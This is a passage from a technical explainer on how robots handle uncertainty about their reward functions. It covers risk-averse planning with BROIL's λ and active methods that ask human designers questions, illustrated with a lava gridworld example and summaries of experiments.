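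In the third row, the average is zero, so no value of λ makes the robot enter, and even at λ = 1 it is indifferent. Giving weight to the average can lead a robot to try something new only if the average reward under the posterior is positive. For a feature without evidence, that positive average has to come from the prior.

The posterior can't determine λ either. It describes what the demonstrator probably wants, whereas λ sets how much average return to give up for protection if that inference is wrong. Two people can agree on every probability and still choose different values of λ. The effect of λ also depends on α. In the earlier example, a robot with λ = 0.97 enters the uncertain patch at α = 0.80, where CVaR is −135, but stays out at α = 0.95, where CVaR is −500.

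One way to justify a value is to treat λ as an allowance for errors in the posterior. As Lobo and colleagues' result implies, BROIL's objective protects against an opponent who can multiply the probability of bad samples by up to (1 − λα)/(1 − α). Suppose past tests show that posteriors of this kind understate bad rewards by up to a factor of k. Solving for λ gives

λ = (1 − k(1 − α)) / α

At α = 0.95, a factor of 2 gives λ = 0.95, and a factor of 10 gives λ = 0.53. The factor has to be based on evidence about how accurate such posteriors have been, which the method doesn't supply. The allowance also doesn't help with a hazard that every sample misses, because multiplying its estimated probability of zero by any factor still gives zero.

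The other justification is that people dislike large losses even when the probabilities are right. Brown and colleagues let the user choose the trade-off, and they warn that a wrong choice can do harm and that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety. But the user isn't always the person at risk. A car's owner might choose a λ that gets her onto the motorway quickly, while the other drivers would have preferred a lower one.

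## Asking a person where the sampled rewards disagree

A robot cannot learn whether an unfamiliar square is lava or gold by adjusting α or λ, but it can often find out by asking a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be "key to addressing misspecified objectives", but their robots never asked any. Later methods use the posterior over rewards to decide what to ask.

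### One question about lava

Suppose dirt is worth −1 per square and the planner has three equally likely samples of the lava weight: −10, −1 and +5. A shortcut crosses two squares of lava and six of dirt, while a detour crosses twelve squares of dirt.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava −1 | Lava +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −26 | −8 | +4 | −10 | −26 |
| Detour | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

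A robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut, and a cautious one takes the detour. Before setting off, the robot shows the designer both routes and asks which is better. The three samples predict different answers. Using the same formula for comparisons as Bayesian REX, with β = 0.5, she picks the detour with probability 99.9% if lava is worth −10, 12% if it is worth −1, and 0.03% if it is worth +5. Bayes' rule then gives:

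| | Before the answer | She picks the shortcut | She picks the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of lava −10 | 33.3% | 0.05% | 89.3% |
| Probability of lava −1 | 33.3% | 46.8% | 10.7% |
| Probability of lava +5 | 33.3% | 53.1% | 0.03% |
| Plan that maximises the average | Shortcut | Shortcut | Detour |
| Plan that maximises CVaR, α = 0.95 | Detour | Shortcut | Detour |

Asking the person raises the cautious robot's return from −12 to −5.5, averaged over the three lava weights and her possible answers. A worst-case planner would have to draw new samples after she answers, because its old samples still include −10.

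To choose between possible questions, most of these methods calculate the expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

H is the entropy in bits, which measures how uncertain the answer is. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the true weights, because people choose somewhat randomly. In the example, the gain is 0.95 − 0.18 = 0.77 bits. If a question compares two lava-free routes of equal length, its answer has one bit of uncertainty, but all of it comes from this randomness, so the gain is zero. A question is informative when the answer is nearly certain under each sampled reward but differs between samples.

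### Choosing among reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applied this rule to questions about reward functions. The designer sees a small set of reward functions and picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment.

In one example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The best flight in training is a $7 nonstop, and she writes a reward function that selects it, without thinking about overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that the nonstop flight is best. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would buy an overnight flight for $6 and the other a daytime flight for $8. Both are poor choices, but by picking the $8 flight she reveals that she minds flying overnight.

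Comparisons between inferior options provide much more information in total than identifying the best option. With ten reward functions, there are ten possibilities for the best one but about 3.6 million possible rankings. Inference also takes less computation with small sets, because the normalising constant sums over only the options offered.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with 20 questions per run, on a choice among 100 flights and on a 10×10 grid of hot and cold objects. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing sets by information gain helped further, especially late in a run, when a random question seldom reduces the little uncertainty that remains. Asking the designer to set the weight of a single feature while the others stayed fixed also worked well.

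The simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate the inference assumed, which real designers won't do. The robot also planned for the posterior mean, so the experiment doesn't show how asking questions works together with risk-averse planning. A more basic problem for lava is that all the questions concern behaviour in one training environment, and Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't learn the weight of a feature absent from that environment.

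### Changing the map

One remedy, described in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), is to have the robot propose a new environment and the designer write a reward function that works there. The robot draws 64 environments at random and proposes the one with the highest expected information gain. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that the designer would respond with exactly the true reward.

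In the test task, a car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway, among two other cars and two traffic cones. With simulated designers and nine rounds of proposals, the method led to better driving in new environments than proposing random environments or the most crowded roads did. The useful environments often looked easy. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the car crashed.

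He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds with each method. The resulting cars broke the fewest rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road, when the robot had chosen environments by information gain. In some of the proposals that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car narrowly missed another vehicle but broke no rule, so a test that counts collisions would not have caught them.

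Four rounds is few, but each one requires more work from the designer than picking from a list. The robot was also limited to proposing arrangements of cars and cones that the researchers' generator could produce. It could ask about lava only if somebody had already put lava in the generator, in which case the designer has probably thought of it.

Risk-averse batch active inverse reward design (Liampas, 2023) instead takes its maps from the environments the robot meets in use. The robot stores these until it has a batch, then asks a person about them. Each question offers five reward functions, chosen to give the most information across the whole batch, and the person picks the best one for each map. Until it can ask about new terrain, the robot plans cautiously, using the per-step minimum or the variance penalty.

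The number of questions understates the work, because a question about ten maps needs ten answers. The table gives both for simulated answers.

| Method | Questions | Maps per question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inverse reward design, one map | about 50 | 1 | about 50 |
| Batches of five maps, up to five questions each | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Batches of five maps, one question each | 3 | 5 | 15 |
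| Batches of ten maps, up to three questions each | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The three batch versions found the true reward function exactly, while the single-map version only came close. Asking about new maps took half as many answers as asking repeatedly about the same five. Liampas also tried accepting one answer for the whole batch, which would save effort, but the posterior then stayed uncertain.

In another test, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier batches, as a lava feature would be if the robot had never encountered lava. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance. While it was still uncertain about the reward, the returns of its cautious plans varied about half as much across the sampled rewards as those of plans that maximised the average return.

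In the main experiments, that protection meant the cautious planner earned much less true reward than the average-maximising one until the questions had settled the reward function, after which the difference disappeared. Liampas measured variance and reward, but not how often the robot entered something harmful, so it is unclear whether the early caution was worth the lost reward. The results do support the expectation that questions would matter more than caution, at least when answers are easy to get.

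### Asking where a mistake would be costly

After the designer picks the shortcut in the lava example, weights of −1 and +5 remain about equally likely. A rule that seeks information about the reward would keep asking which is right, although the robot prefers the shortcut to the detour either way. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, direct questions at possible losses instead. Their method, ActiveVaR, asks for a demonstration at the state

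s* = argmax over s of VaR_α [ V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s) ]

Here π is the best policy for the most probable reward, and the difference in brackets is that policy's loss from s if R is the true reward. VaR at α = 0.95 is the loss that at most 5% of the sampled rewards exceed. The robot stops asking when the highest VaR falls below a chosen limit, such as 5% of the best possible return.

In the lava example, a robot that plans to take the shortcut loses 14 if lava is worth −10 and loses nothing otherwise. Before the robot asks the designer, the probability of that loss is one third, so VaR is 14 and the robot should ask. After the designer picks the shortcut, the probability is 0.05%, so VaR is zero and the robot can stop asking.

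One example of the advantage is a grid where every route from the right-hand side crosses blue cells. The robot can't avoid blue from there, however bad it is, so ActiveVaR moves on to ask about yellow cells. An older rule, which asks wherever the demonstrator's action is hardest to predict, asks about blue again.

In 8×8 gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced losses faster than the older rule. In a grid with a barrier and few informative features, asking random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01. When features were dense and the person critiqued the robot's own attempts, ActiveVaR had only a small advantage over random questions, since almost any question was informative.

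Like VaR, the stopping rule at α = 0.95 ignores how bad the worst 5% of cases are, so the robot may never ask about a route that is catastrophic under only 4% of the sampled rewards.

ActiveVaR can also query the wrong state, because a large loss from one starting state may come from a decision many steps later. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a rule that selects queries for information about whether the robot's action in each state is correct, nearly correct or wrong. On a 10×10 grid with two starting states, a version that gives more weight to states the robot frequently visits needed 50 single-action answers to reach the optimal return. ActiveVaR did worse there but roughly matched the new rules on an 8×8 grid where the robot could start anywhere.

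The expected number of questions under the unweighted rule has a proven upper limit. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this limit is more than a trillion for the 10×10 grid, so it shows only that the process ends. In a simpler grid with mud, water and lava, ten demonstrations were enough in all 16 runs. However, the prior there confined all three rewards to between −100 and 0, which ruled out gold in advance.

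These experiments used grids small enough for exact planning. In the 2026 paper on QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues used their neural-network posterior to choose questions in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task. Choosing questions with either ActiveVaR or a rule based on information about the reward worked substantially better than choosing them at random.

### Unreliable answers

The lava example assumed that large mistakes are very rare. Suppose instead that the designer picks the wrong route 10% of the time, however much is at stake. After she picks the shortcut, a lava weight of −10 has a probability of 5.3%, which is enough to fill the worst 5% of outcomes. A robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.95 therefore still takes the detour. If she gives the same answer again, the probability falls to 0.6%, CVaR rises to −10.2, and the robot takes the shortcut.

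Asking repeatedly doesn't correct systematic errors, such as a person mistaking the lava in the picture for red soil. In simulations, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that noisier answers raised the number of questions needed but increased the advantage of well-chosen questions over the alternative.

Because people also overlook things, Merker and colleagues add an explanation to each question that names the features the robot is unsure about. They combine these explanations with their flat prior for features the demonstrator neglected, so that the questions focus on those features. In simulated robot-arm tasks, the flat prior alone improved performance over standard question selection by an average of 13% after five questions, and by up to 30.8% after four.

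Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks, in which a robot arm carried a mug past a laptop and a person. The prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could have identified it on its own.

Explanations can direct too much attention to one feature. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves.

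### Questions that never arise

Every rule above relies on disagreement among the candidates, so none can find an error they all share. On the map of plain colour values, every reward function that prefers the target to grass also rewards lava. The candidates all imply that the designer will like a route through lava, so a question about it appears almost worthless. If lava and dirt have identical features, every candidate assigns the two routes the same reward, and the expected gain from asking is exactly zero.

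More questions can't make up for a reward model that is too simple to represent the true reward. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, the accuracy of the learned reward levelled off when the model was too simple in this way. Mindermann and colleagues saw a more dangerous version of the problem when they fitted a linear reward to a designer whose true reward was not linear. The posterior became very certain while performance in new environments remained poor, so a robot that asks only when it is uncertain would have stopped asking.

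He and Dragan's method partly solves this problem, because the designer watches the robot's behaviour in each proposed environment and can add a missing feature. The program then uses the new feature to repeat the inference over all her earlier answers. But she has to see the failure first, and a rule that selects questions by disagreement is not designed to expose it. Occasional random questions, or questions prompted by unusual sensor readings, would give her a chance to notice something that none of the candidates predicts.
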